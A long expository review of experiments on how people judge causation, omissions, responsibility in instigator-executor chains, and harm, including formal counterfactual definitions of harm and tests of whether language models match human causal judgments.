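People usually rate an action as more of a cause than a failure to act, even when the result is the same. Process theorists can easily explain this "action effect", because an action transfers force to the result and an omission doesn't. In *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019) propose instead that people can more easily imagine someone not doing what she did than doing something she didn't do. They therefore notice more often that a result depended on an action than that it depended on an omission.

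The two explanations make the same prediction in ordinary cases but opposite predictions when either of two events is enough to produce the outcome. In one story, Ned's motorboat starts if its motor is in the lock position. He either moves the motor into that position or finds it there and leaves it alone. In another version, the boat starts if the motor is in the lock position or the gear is in neutral, and both are true. If actions get higher ratings because they transfer force, Ned's action should get the higher rating in this version too. If they get higher ratings because people readily imagine their absence, the order should reverse, as it does for unusual events.

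The necessity-sufficiency model shows why. Suppose the prior probability is 0.3 that Ned acts, 0.7 that he leaves the motor alone, and 0.5 that the other event happens. When both events are needed for the result, the model gives the action a causal score of 0.85 and the inaction 0.65. When either is enough, the scores are 0.3 and 0.7. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the result happened because of what the person did or didn't do, and their average ratings followed the same pattern.

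| | Action | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| Boat and similar stories, one condition | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Boat and similar stories, either of two conditions enough | 2.72 | 4.11 |
| New stories, both events needed | 6.25 | 5.51 |
| New stories, either event enough | 3.26 | 4.50 |

Each of the first two rows is based on 806 people and the last two together on 1,695, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance. A theory that relies on force alone can't account for the reversal, though Henne and colleagues accept that force may still matter in some judgments.

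Henne and colleagues have less evidence that people consider the alternatives to actions more than the alternatives to inactions. When asked how relevant it was to consider the alternative to what Ned did, participants rated the alternatives to actions no more relevant than the alternatives to inactions. The same kind of question had helped Kominsky and Phillips explain the effect of ignorance. The process may be unconscious, as Henne and colleagues suggest, but then the only evidence for it is that it predicts the ratings. The two versions of the boat story also differ in timing. When Ned moves the motor, the gear is already in neutral, so the boat was ready to start before he did anything. When he leaves the motor alone, neither condition came first. Some participants may have given the action a low rating because it came too late to matter.

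Clarke and colleagues found no action effect in their collisions. People rated Rachel's turning left at 6.08 and her not braking at 5.98. But only about 50 people rated each statement, too few to reliably detect the half-point gap in the first boat experiment. Also, once a driver has run a red light, people may no longer care whether the story describes something she did or something she failed to do. People also tend to judge harmful actions as morally worse than equally harmful omissions, and some researchers trace this omission bias to the action effect.

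### What would the missing action have been?

It is fairly simple to imagine a scene without an action that someone took, but harder to imagine an action that didn't happen, because it could have gone in different ways. Suppose Billy drives past a crashed car with an unconscious driver inside, and the driver later dies. If Billy had stopped, he might have saved her, or he might have panicked and made things worse. Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg call this the underspecification problem in *Marbles in Inaction*, and extend the counterfactual simulation model to solve it.

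In their animations, ball A stays still while ball B rolls through a gate or misses it. To assess whether B went through because A didn't hit it, the model repeatedly simulates A moving, varying when it starts, its direction and its speed. It discards runs in which the balls don't collide, then counts how often the collision would have changed the outcome. Knocking a ball off course is easier than knocking one into a gate, so the model predicts that people will more readily agree that B went through because A didn't hit it than that B missed because A didn't hit it. The first experiment, with 476 people, found this difference in causal ratings and in other participants' estimates of what a collision would have done.

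Expectations narrow the range of actions people imagine. Suppose the balls are marbles, and A belongs to Andy, who wants to keep Ben's marble out but forgets to take his shot. The model then simulates only well-aimed shots with a little error. Nearly all of them would have kept Ben's marble out, so it predicts that people will rate Andy's failure as more of a cause. Gerstenberg and Stephan (2021) later reported, in *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission*, that both the physical layout and people's expectations affected judgments. By the same reasoning, people should rate Billy's driving past as more of a cause if he is a paramedic, because they would be surer that his help would have worked.

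This account explains how people judge an omission once they are asked about it, but not why they think of that omission at all. Clarke and colleagues describe a study by Livengood and Machery in which Susan climbs a rope to the rafters of a gym. She certainly wouldn't have reached them if the rope had broken, yet participants rated the statement "the rope not breaking caused Susan to reach the rafters" only 2.73 out of 7 on average. Being sure that an event would have changed the outcome is evidently not enough for people to call its absence a cause. Norms may also matter, since ropes are meant to hold.

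### Who acted last

When several people contribute to a result, the order in which they act can affect whom others name as the cause. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, gave participants a story about Alice and Zoe, who use the same central computer at work. If two people are logged in at once, the computer sends an empty email to an address that doesn't exist. Nobody knows it does this. Participants were asked who had caused the email and could answer Alice, Zoe, both, neither or not sure. When the women logged in at the same time, 81.5 per cent chose both. When one logged in half an hour after the other, 39.5 per cent chose both and 43.9 per cent chose only the later one.

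The psychologist Barbara Spellman proposed that people pick whichever event raised the probability of the result the most. Suppose each woman has a 50 per cent chance of logging in that morning. The chance of an email starts at 25 per cent, rises to 50 after the first login and reaches 100 after the second, so the second raises it more. In a row of dominoes, the first push makes it almost certain that the last domino will fall, and each later fall adds little, so people would pick the push. Spellman's proposal therefore predicts that people will pick the last event when the events are independent and the first when each causes the next.

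Breaking a rule mattered more than acting last. In another version, the company lets only Alice log in during the morning, so that someone is always free to answer the phones. Zoe logs in at 9 anyway, and Alice follows at 9:30. Although Alice acted last, 62.7 per cent named Zoe alone as the cause. The rule had nothing to do with emails, so this is another case where people see someone as more of a cause because she broke an irrelevant rule.

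In the same experiment, when nobody broke a rule, 11.1 per cent of people said that neither woman was the cause if the two logins sent an empty email, and 43.2 per cent said so if the logins deleted important customer emails. The blame explanation doesn't predict this increase, because a wish to blame someone for the loss should have had the opposite effect. Reuter and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to hold someone responsible for a bad result she neither intended nor foresaw, and that this affects whom they call a cause.

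### The person who orders and the person who acts

In a causal chain, one event brings about the next, as when Adam tells Ben to attack Veronica, Ben does so and she dies. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies of such cases with participants in the UK. In the first story, Adam finds Ben online, gives him specific instructions and tells him to make the attack look like an accident. At the trial, Ben says he wouldn't have done it if Adam hadn't told him to, and Adam says Ben's actions were the main cause of the death.

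Ninety people rated how much each man was the cause, how much he was to blame and how much punishment he deserved. Each person answered twice, once freely from 0 to 100 and once with the ratings for the two men adding up to 100. The researchers converted the free ratings into shares and averaged the two sets.

| | Adam, who gave the order | Ben, who carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 41.6 | 58.4 |
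| Blame | 45.8 | 54.2 |
| Punishment | 45.6 | 54.4 |

US and UK law generally treats a person who hires a killer as at least as culpable as the killer. These participants gave Ben the larger share on every measure.

In the fourth study, which used three different stories, 384 people estimated how likely the death would still have been without each man. Their average estimate was 14.8 per cent without the instigator and 22.6 per cent without the executor. Both men count equally as causes under a yes-or-no but-for test, since the death as it happened needed both. On a graded version, which measures how likely each person was to have made the difference, the instigator scores about 85 out of 100 and the executor about 77. Yet the same participants rated the executor as more of a cause. They also rated what the instigator would have done if the executor had been unavailable. The likelihood that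 he would have found someone else averaged 68.6 out of 100, and the likelihood that he would have done it himself averaged 43.3.

These answers are hard to reconcile. If participants thought the instigator would probably have found someone else, they should have given the victim more than a 22.6 per cent chance of dying without the executor. They may have been thinking of that particular death, or they may have thought that the next recruit would refuse. The small gap between 14.8 and 22.6 is therefore a rough measure of how replaceable the executor seemed. The result is awkward for the but-for account because the causal ratings went clearly in the opposite direction.

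In the chain of billiard balls described earlier, the simulation model gives the starter ball a much higher score than the middle ball. The executor is in the middle ball's position but gets the higher rating. One obvious difference is that he could have refused. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré argued that people tend to attribute a result to an intervening voluntary human act, but look further back for the cause when the intervening event was physical, such as a gust of wind that spreads a fire.

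Cheung and colleagues consider several other explanations for the executor's higher rating. He touched the victim, which matters on process theories, and he had the last chance to prevent her death. Changes in how he attacked would have altered her injuries more than changes in the instructions he received, which makes him more of a how-cause. The researchers conclude that something other than counterfactual reasoning must explain the rating, but how-causation is defined by a counterfactual. Their result therefore counts against using necessity alone, not against counterfactual theories in general. Spellman's rule might also favour the executor if people thought that most men in his position would back out, but the studies didn't measure how likely participants thought he was to go through with it.

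### What intention and distance changed

The instruction to "attack" Veronica leaves it unclear whether Adam wanted her dead, so in the third study, with 136 people, he told Ben either to kill her or only to "rough up" Veronica. Ben either meant to kill her or killed her by accident. When Adam wanted her only injured, participants rated Ben as clearly more of a cause than Adam, with 76 per cent giving Ben the highest possible rating and 33 per cent giving it to Adam. When Adam wanted her dead, the two men's ratings did not differ reliably.

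The gap narrowed in the same way in the larger fourth study, but the executor still received higher ratings overall. The gap widened when the executor meant to kill, an effect that the third study was too small to detect. In the fourth study, the instigator's intent reliably changed only the difference between the two men's ratings, not either man's causal or blame rating on its own. Cheung and colleagues nevertheless summarise their findings by saying that the instigator's intent reduced blame for the executor.

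Distance from the death mattered less. In the second study, with 256 people, some participants read that Veronica survived with a damaged leg and later died when it made her fall downstairs. In this version and the equivalent versions of two other stories, participants rated both men as slightly less of a cause and slightly less deserving of punishment, but blamed them about as much. They rated the two men about equally in the killing story, as in an earlier study with the same story, but still rated the executor higher in the two new stories. When the stories in the fourth study stated everyone's intentions, distance no longer had a reliable effect on ratings of cause, blame or punishment, though it still made the death seem less foreseeable. Perhaps people use distance mainly as a clue to what someone expected, and need it less when the story makes that clear.

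### People who could have been replaced

Ben is arguably less responsible if he was easy to replace. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2023) varied how many replacements a person had and how likely each was to have been available. Across three experiments, people held someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. Wu and Gerstenberg's model predicted these judgments well, and did better than alternatives that used only features of what actually happened. Participants judged either people or objects. The *Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'* corrects the paper's statement that they were assigned to these versions at random. In each experiment, the first 50 participants judged people and the next 50 judged objects. This weakens comparisons between people and objects more than it weakens the finding about replacements.

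In the hired-attacker studies, participants rated the instigator about three points higher as a cause for every ten points more likely they thought it was that he would have found someone else. Their answers to the counterfactual questions did not reliably predict how they rated the executor. This analysis was exploratory, and ratings of the executor were often so close to the top of the scale that there was little variation to predict. People may also refuse to accept "someone else would have done it" as an excuse for a killing, even if they accept it for something less serious.

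An experiment by Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard provides similar evidence from a milder wrong. Kathy keeps two dollars in a jar for milk, and her roommates Scott and Frederick each take one without permission. When milk costs one dollar, she could still have bought it if either man had left his dollar. When it costs two, either theft was enough to stop her. Participants rated Scott 5.14 out of 7 when milk cost one dollar and 6.07 when it cost two, and Frederick's ratings were similar. So they rated each thief higher when the other's theft had made his own unnecessary. With a prior of 0.1 for each theft and *s* at 0, the necessity-sufficiency model predicts the wrong order, with 0.91 for one-dollar milk and 0.10 for two-dollar milk. The effect-size model predicts the right order, with 0.30 and 0.69.

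*Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) reports three experiments in which people assigned more responsibility to group members who could influence others, and more still to those who knew the impact they could have. Adam had that kind of influence and knew it, but participants still put Ben first. Hu and colleagues measured responsibility within a group, whereas Cheung and colleagues measured cause, blame and punishment for a violent crime. People may generally hold those with influence more responsible, and still hold someone who knowingly and directly does serious harm the most responsible.

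### Handing a task to an AI agent

Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to clear out old files, and it deletes a folder she needed. If people judged the agent as they judged Ben, they would rate it as more of a cause than the customer, even if they believed any other agent would have done the same. They would also rate the two more equally if she had wanted the folder deleted. If they judged the agent as they judge a gust of wind or a billiard ball, they would trace the harm back to the customer.

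The studies by Cheung and colleagues don't show which of these would happen. Every executor in them was a man who understood the request and could have refused it, and it made sense to ask how much he should be punished. Every instigator had asked for violence, even when he didn't want anyone to die. The results therefore don't show how much of the harm people would attribute to someone who, unlike Adam, gave an innocent or merely careless instruction. Causal ratings also don't settle who is responsible for the loss, since the law did not rank Adam and Ben as the participants did.

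The customer may also have failed to check the list of files before the agent deleted them. The experiments on omissions suggest that people would call this failure a cause mainly if checking was her job, just as most people named Kate only when she was the backup. So a company that makes an employee responsible for approving an agent's deletions may also make people likely to name her as a cause when something goes wrong. On the simulation account, people would also consider whether her check would have caught the mistake. If she had to approve 400 deletions an hour, they might reasonably decide that it wouldn't have.

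## Do people judge harm by comparing it with what would have happened?

An employee who approves a bad deletion may have helped to cause the loss of a customer's folder. Whether she harmed the customer is a separate question, because a scheduled clean-up might have deleted the folder minutes later. Most of the experiments described so far asked about causes, blame or responsibility. There is less evidence on harm, partly because researchers usually write the injury into the story and then ask participants about the person involved.

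If people use the counterfactual comparative account, they should stop calling an event harmful once they learn that the person would have been no better off without it. To test this, researchers need to change what would have happened to someone while keeping what did happen the same. An experiment inspired by a puzzle about future generations came close to this.

### People who would not have existed

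In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described the nonidentity problem. Suppose a government uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them, and 175 years later its citizens live in a badly degraded environment. Over so long a time, the policy also affects which people are born, so if the government had conserved, a completely different population would have been alive. Nobody in the degraded world is worse off than they would have been, because they would not have existed. On the comparative account the policy harmed none of them, yet it still seems wrong.

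Some philosophers reply that harming someone doesn't require making her worse off. Others, including Parfit, hold that a policy can be wrong without wronging any particular person. Nearly all of them feel that the policy is wrong, even David Boonin, who argues that this feeling is mistaken. But some philosophers who taught the problem noticed that many of their students didn't feel this way. The philosophers couldn't run an experiment that decided who would be born, so they used a game about money instead.

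### One recipient or eleven possible recipients

In the dictator game, player A receives a dollar and decides how much of it to give to player B, in ten-cent steps. B can't refuse or bargain. The researchers recruited 354 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned half of them to be A. Everyone also received 50 cents for taking part. The players then said whether A's transfer had harmed B, and whether any A who gives nothing harms B.

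In the variant, each of 176 As faced eleven possible recipients, B0 to B10, one for each amount A could give. If A gave nothing, the recipient was B0. If A gave ten cents, it was B1, and so on. Only the matching recipient learned about the game, and A knew this. The other ten filled in an unrelated survey. B0 could not have done better, because a more generous A would have paid someone else.

| | Ordinary game | Eleven possible recipients |
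|---|---|---|
| Average transfer | $0.238 | $0.155 |
| As who kept the whole dollar | 56 of 177 | 81 of 176 |
| As who split it equally | 38 of 177 | 21 of 176 |
| Players who said that giving nothing harms the recipient | 45% | 19% |
| As who said their own transfer did harm | 19% | 8% |
| Recipients who said the transfer harmed them | 31% | 16% |
| Recipients who called the transfer fair | 42% | 57% |

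The comparative account predicts the fall from 45 to 19 per cent, but its two best-known rivals don't. On the non-comparative account, an act harms someone if it puts her in a state that is bad in itself, and going home with 50 cents is hardly a bad state to be in. On the temporal account, an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she was before, and B had no bonus to lose. Both accounts imply that giving nothing is harmless in either game. Players in role A who had kept the dollar had a motive to deny doing harm, but agreement also fell, from 48 to 23 per cent, among recipients, who had no such motive.

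However, 55 per cent of players in the ordinary game said that giving nothing did no harm, although any transfer would have made B better off. They may hold one of the rival accounts, which this game can't distinguish between, or they may think that withholding a benefit is different from doing harm. The philosopher Ben Bradley has rejected the comparative account partly because it blurs that difference. The players were split almost evenly, so no single account is likely to describe what most people mean by harm.

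The 19 per cent who still saw harm in the variant are harder to explain, since none of the three accounts predicts their answer. The researchers suggest that philosophers may have overlooked some notion of harm, or that people attach the word to different features in different situations. Some players may have been thinking of the other ten people, each of whom would have received something if A had chosen the amount that belonged to her. Others may have used "harm" to mean "treat badly". The fairness ratings make this last possibility more plausible, because recipients in the variant received less money but called the transfer fair more often. If the rule change made recipients feel less aggrieved, this could have lowered their harm ratings without any comparison of outcomes.

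The researchers call their results suggestive. The game's stakes were a few cents, which matter far less than a ruined climate. Everyone in the game already existed, and they received their money at once instead of generations later. One of the researchers has since studied whether people give less simply because more recipients are involved, which might explain part of the drop in giving. The variant was also harder to understand. It took 824 attempts to collect 352 usable sets of answers, compared with 622 for 354 in the ordinary game, though the variant also had an extra comprehension question. The A players gave their opinions about harm after choosing, so the results don't show that thinking a low transfer harmless made them less generous. The researchers propose raising the stakes, for example with choices that range from a $1,000 gift to ten mild electric shocks.

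### Four ways for a cart to hit someone

Nobody is injured in the dictator game. In every story that Barry, Lindauer and Øverland gave participants in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom, who would have escaped if John had behaved differently.

- Push: John pushes the cart.
- Stayback: the cart is already rolling, and John doesn't put a rock in its way.
- Interpose: the cart is already rolling and Tom could get clear, but John puts down a rock that stops him.
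- Remove: a rock would have stopped the cart, and John takes it away.

In half the versions John knew what would happen and could easily have prevented it. In the other half he didn't know and could not have been expected to. Philosophers agree that John does harm in Push and allows it in Stayback, but disagree about the other two stories. Three experiments each used a different group of 240 people, with 30 reading each version. In the first, people had to choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm", and their answers to Interpose and Remove fell between their answers to Push and Stayback. In the second, people could also choose "enabling harm". In the third, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

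| | Doing | Allowing | Enabling | Should compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, John knew | 80% | 7% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Push, John didn't know | 33% | 13% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Stayback, John knew | 3% | 77% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Stayback, John didn't know | 3% | 80% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Interpose, John knew | 33% | 13% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose, John didn't know | 7% | 17% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Remove, John knew | 33% | 30% | 37% | 5.87 |
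| Remove, John didn't know | 13% | 23% | 63% | 2.50 |

Barry and Øverland had argued that enabling harm is a category of its own. They held that someone who does harm starts a complete causal process that reaches the victim, while someone who enables harm acts without a complete process running from the act to the injury, as when John takes away the rock that would have stopped the cart. The answers to Interpose fit this view well. The answers to Remove fit it less well when John knew about Tom, because participants divided almost equally among the three labels. When John didn't know about Tom, more than half of participants said he enabled harm by pushing the cart, although his push set it moving. People seem to have chosen the label partly by how much they blamed him.

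The compensation ratings also reflect blame. When John knew, people thought he owed Tom about as much for moving a rock as for pushing the cart. When he didn't know, they thought he owed no more for moving a rock than for standing by.

On the comparative account, John harms Tom equally in all four stories, because Tom loses the same thing each time. The results show that an evaluator that measured only how much worse off Tom was would miss much of what people care about when they decide what John owes. They aren't evidence against the account as a definition of harm, because participants already knew that the cart had injured Tom, and a person can believe that John harmed him equally in every story but owes him more in some.

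### Omission bias

Omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions as morally worse than equally harmful omissions, involves a similar distinction. Researchers first studied it in parents who feared a vaccine's side effects more than the disease. Spranca, Minsk and Baron tested it more simply in 1991, and *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated that test in a preregistered study of 313 Americans.

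In one story, John is about to play a famous opponent, Ivan, in a tennis final with a $20,000 prize. He knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains it. In some versions John recommends the dressing, and in another Ivan orders it unprompted and John keeps quiet. Ivan falls ill either way, and he would have ordered something else if John had behaved differently. In the second story, Ellen sees a road accident that was Lyle's fault. She either tells the police that the other driver, Peter, caused it, or says nothing. Either way, Peter would have been spared if she had told the truth.

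Participants rated the actions as more immoral than the omissions, by 0.45 standard deviations for the tennis story and 0.47 for the accident. They also awarded the victims more money when someone acted (by 0.53 and 0.40 standard deviations). In the original experiment, each person read all the versions of a story, and critics had suggested that the bias might depend on seeing them side by side. In the replication, each person read only one version of each story, so those who judged an omission had no matching action to compare it with.

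This preference may not be a bias, because participants didn't think the versions differed only in whether the person acted. They also rated the actions as more intentional (0.28 and 0.58), and people may reasonably judge a more deliberate harm more harshly. The researchers also reported that actions seemed more causal, but they measured this with the statement "John understood that his behavior would affect Ivan in the way that it did", which is about what John knew and so tells us little about the action effect.

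The study also varied the outcomes, but not in a way that tests judgments of harm. In the "no harm" versions of the tennis story, Ivan still got the stomach ache but won the match. That may be why the match result made little difference to how people judged John. In the accident story, people judged Ellen more harshly and awarded Peter more when the police fined him than when they fined Lyle.

People also judge omissions more leniently when it is hard to find a victim. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, had 151 students rate twelve kinds of wrongdoing from 0 to 100, each committed once by acting and once by not acting. Making someone fall from a ladder averaged 20.0 and letting them fall averaged 11.8. For flag-burning, the act averaged 11.6 and the omission 6.9. The difference was statistically reliable for every kind of wrongdoing except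 smoking marijuana, though four of the differences disappeared among students who rated the actions first. Since flag-burning injures nobody, the leniency can't come only from judging that omissions do less harm.

### Two formulas for machines

These findings matter to anyone who wants a machine to recognise harm, because a program needs a rule for what to compare with what. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the comparative account into a number. They compare what the person got with what she would have got if the agent had taken a stated default action:

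harm = Σ P(y* | what happened, default action instead) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y* stands for each outcome that might have followed from the default action, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The "max" leaves out outcomes that would have been no better for her.

Suppose a disease kills half of the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. A second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Eighty per cent of patients survive under either treatment (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 for the first), so a program that counts only survivors rates them equally. Now suppose harm is measured against no treatment, with survival worth 1 and death worth 0. Patients who die after the first treatment would have died anyway, so its harm is 0. Half of those killed by the second would have lived without it, so its expected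 harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Richens and colleagues then multiply the harm by a number for how much the agent should avoid causing it, and subtract the result from the score. In a model of doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a slightly lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90 per cent and the average benefit by only 2 per cent. They also prove more generally that a program that scores outcomes without comparing them with what would have happened otherwise can pick needlessly harmful actions when conditions change, even after retraining. The proof assumes their definition of harm, so it won't persuade someone who rejects that definition.

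Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a yes-or-no definition. An action harms someone if it causes outcome o, where a different action would have led to o′, and

u(o) < d and u(o) < u(o′)

Here u is the value of an outcome and d is a default value, the level the person could expect. "Causes" means the same as in the earlier example of the assassin and his backup, so we may hold other facts at their actual values while we work out o′.

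Both conditions are necessary. Suppose surgery can give a patient only temporary relief from a disease. A successful operation leaves her below the default of good health, but no alternative would have been better, so the surgeon hasn't harmed her. The default condition rules out harm in the opposite situation, when something better was possible but the person had no claim to it.

### A theft and a missing gift

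Alice steals Bob's golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob, and not having them is worth 0.

In the formula from Richens and colleagues, the default is that Alice doesn't steal. Eve then takes the clubs, Bob still ends up with 0, and the harm is 0 − 0 = 0. Richens and colleagues find this unacceptable, so for cases like this they use a second version that counts only the effect of Alice's act on Bob and ignores its effect on Eve. Eve didn't actually steal anything, so this version assumes she doesn't steal in the default either. Bob then keeps his clubs, and the harm is 1 − 0 = 1.

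Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict in one step, because their definition of a cause already allows us to hold Eve fixed. Without the theft Bob would have had 1 instead of 0, and the default is 1 because the clubs were his, so Alice harmed him. By similar reasoning, they think a military drone harmed the refugees in a camp that it mistook for a rebel base and bombed, even though the rebels were about to kill everyone there. They also object that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose which effects to ignore, so whoever builds the model has more freedom to get the answer she wants.

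Suppose Alice considers giving Bob a set of clubs and decides not to. On the plain comparative account, she harmed him, because he would have been better off with them. Richens and colleagues take "no gift" as the default action, which is what Alice did, so the harm is 0. Beckers and colleagues set the default at the value of having no clubs, which is 0. Bob's outcome is no worse than that, so they find no harm either. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, both defaults change, and withholding the clubs counts as harm under both definitions. The default plays much the same role here as the gardener's duty to water the flowers.

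The definitions can still give different results. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If the default action is to follow medical guidelines, and the doctor did so, Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm. They could respond by choosing "no drug" as the default, which they recommend for measuring the harm a medicine does. But then someone has to decide which question is being asked before applying the formula.

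In another problem case, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car, and injures its passenger, Bob, less badly than the crash would have. If the default is to do nothing, Richens and colleagues' basic formula gives zero harm. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the only alternative was worse. Bob says he could have steered round the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him is included as an option, the car strictly harmed him. Similarly, shutting down the overheating server for an hour harms its customers but does not strictly harm them, unless somebody could have cooled it instead.

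Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition is too slow to compute except in simple models and doesn't work for their model of drug doses, where the dose can take any value. Beckers and colleagues accept that it is slow in general but expect the models people need for judging harm to be small.

### Which verdicts people share

Both teams checked their definitions against their own intuitions and those of other philosophers, and neither paper reports asking participants about the theft or the missing gift. It appears that no experiment has directly asked people whether the victim in a preemption case was harmed. Participants in the billiard-ball experiments judged only causation. Their answers to the preemption clip suggest most people would agree that Alice caused Bob's loss, but they might still disagree about whether she left him worse off.

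The dictator game comes closer to testing the missing gift. If people expect A to share, the default in the ordinary game is something like an equal split, and giving nothing does harm under both definitions, as 45 per cent of players said. If people think A owes nothing, giving nothing does no harm under either definition, as 55 per cent said. The definitions can therefore fit both groups, and they predict a player's answer only if researchers separately find out what that player expected A to give. Beckers and colleagues similarly say that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Researchers could easily test this by asking Americans and Europeans about the same waiter.

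In the variant, B0 gets nothing no matter what A does, so in the simplest model of the game A does not harm her under either definition. This fits the fall to 19 per cent. But we could treat the choice of recipient as a separate step in the model and hold it fixed, as we held Eve fixed. B0 then remains the recipient, a larger transfer would have gone to her, and A harms her under Beckers and colleagues' definition if she could expect a share. Some of the 19 per cent may have pictured the game this way, with A facing one person and giving her nothing.

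## Do language models judge causes as people do?

Both formulas for harm require working out what the action caused and what would have happened without it. An AI evaluator that reads records of conduct would probably rely on a language model for this. Language models learn to predict text written mostly by people, so we might expect them to share people's habits of judgment, including the norm effect. Researchers have compared models with people on three different abilities, and a model can be good at one and bad at another.

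The patient with the wrong tablets shows how the three tasks differ. Causal selection means choosing among causes, such as the pharmacist's mistake and the son's part in it, and the only standard is what people say. Causal inference means estimating the probability of something unseen, such as whether she took the wrong tablets given that she is ill, and probability theory limits which answers make sense. Detecting a correlation means checking whether patients who took a tablet fared differently from those who didn't, which is arithmetic.

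### A test made from psychologists' stories

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built *MoCa*, the first large test of causal selection drawn from psychology papers. They took 144 stories from 20 papers and asked 25 people to answer yes or no to a causal question about each. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can support only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who is not allowed to get on, climbs up and the horse breaks. People tend to agree that Billy caused it to break.

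Two experts marked each story for six factors: whether the outcome needed all the events or only one, whether the person knew what she was doing, whether the norm was statistical or prescriptive, whether the event was normal, whether it was an action or an omission, and whether it came early or late.

The researchers classed a story as "yes" if more than 60 per cent of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40 per cent did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. They classed the models' answers in the same way, and the agreement score is the share of stories on which a model's class matched people's. GPT-4 scored highest, at 43.1 per cent. OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 scored 41.3, Anthropic's first Claude 36.1 and GPT-3.5-turbo 35.4. Always answering no would have scored 34.7, because 50 of the 144 stories were "no" stories.

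This scoring method is harsh. If exactly half of all people would say yes to a story, there is still a 23 per cent chance that a sample of 25 people would label it a "yes" or a "no", so even a perfect imitator of human opinion would lose marks. But GPT-4 also did poorly on the 98 clear-cut stories. Given one "yes" story and one "no" story, it would have ranked them correctly about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

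GPT-4's errors don't seem to come from misreading the stories. Nie and colleagues took ten causal stories that each of four models had got wrong and asked the model to explain its answer. The small text-curie-001 got the facts of the story wrong in eight of the ten, and GPT-4 in none. Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person made little difference to its causal judgments.

### What the overall score hides

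Two models with the same score can make opposite mistakes. Suppose a test has 100 stories, and in 50 of them the person broke a rule. People judge the person to be a cause in 40 of the rule-breaking stories and 10 of the others. Model A gives the same answers as people, except that it says the rule-breaker was not a cause in 10 of those 40 stories. Model B also gives the same answers, except that it says the rule-breaker was a cause in all 50. Both models agree with people on 90 of the 100 stories, but Model A is too lenient towards rule-breakers and Model B is too severe.

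Nie and colleagues looked for such differences using a statistic called the average marginal component effect. For each factor, they took the average probability of a "yes" in stories with one version of the factor and subtracted the average in stories with the other version. In the imagined example, breaking a rule raises the probability of a "yes" by 60 percentage points for people (80 per cent minus 20), 40 for Model A and 80 for Model B.

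Among people, an abnormal event raised the probability of a "yes" by about 25 percentage points. Text-davinci-003 reacted to abnormal events more strongly than people did, while three smaller models showed no preference for them. People said yes more often when the story involved a prescriptive norm, as did GPT-4 and the first Claude, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT leaned strongly towards statistical norms, giving more weight to what was unusual than to what was forbidden. Text-davinci-003 had the second-highest agreement score and ranked the clear-cut stories better than any other model, so a company choosing an evaluator by its overall score might well have picked it despite this difference from people.

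Looking at one factor at a time can also mislead. In Icard and colleagues' experiment, breaking a rule raised people's ratings by 2.24 points when both events were needed and lowered them by 0.93 when either was enough, an average rise of about two-thirds of a point. A model that raised its ratings by two-thirds of a point in both situations would have the same average effect but show no abnormal deflation. To detect inflation and deflation, researchers have to look at an event's normality and the story's structure together. The MoCa stories also come from 20 sets of experimenters who did not balance the six factors against each other, so an apparent effect of one factor may be partly due to another.

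### Making a model follow a theory

If models weigh the factors unlike people, one remedy is to do the weighing for them. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, did this with a system called HCR-Reasoner (AC-Reason in an earlier version). It works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the possible causes in the story and the outcome. It notes whether each event happened, in what order, and which one the question is about.
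2. For each possible cause, the model answers five yes-or-no questions. Was it necessary? Was it sufficient? Did it break a norm? Did someone do it knowingly? And does it meet the formal definition of a cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl?
3. A fixed set of rules turns these answers into a verdict.

The Halpern-Pearl definition holds other facts at their actual values, as the remedy for the poisoning case did.

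| The event in question | Did it cause the outcome? |
|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | Yes |
| Sufficient but not necessary, and the events came at different times | Yes if it came first |
| Sufficient but not necessary, and the events came together | Yes if the model finds no other event more responsible, judging by norms and intentions |
| Meets the formal definition but is not sufficient | Yes if it broke a norm or was intentional; otherwise only if the model finds it the most responsible, judging by order |
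| None of these | No |

In one version of the story about the unoiled machine, oiling it is Janet's job alone, but Kate notices that Janet has forgotten and does nothing. Kate's failure to act meets the formal definition of a cause, since the machine would have kept running if she had oiled it. It isn't a sufficient cause, because Janet could have oiled the machine, and Kate broke no norm. But Kate knowingly left the machine alone, so the answer under the rules is "yes", and people also answered "yes".

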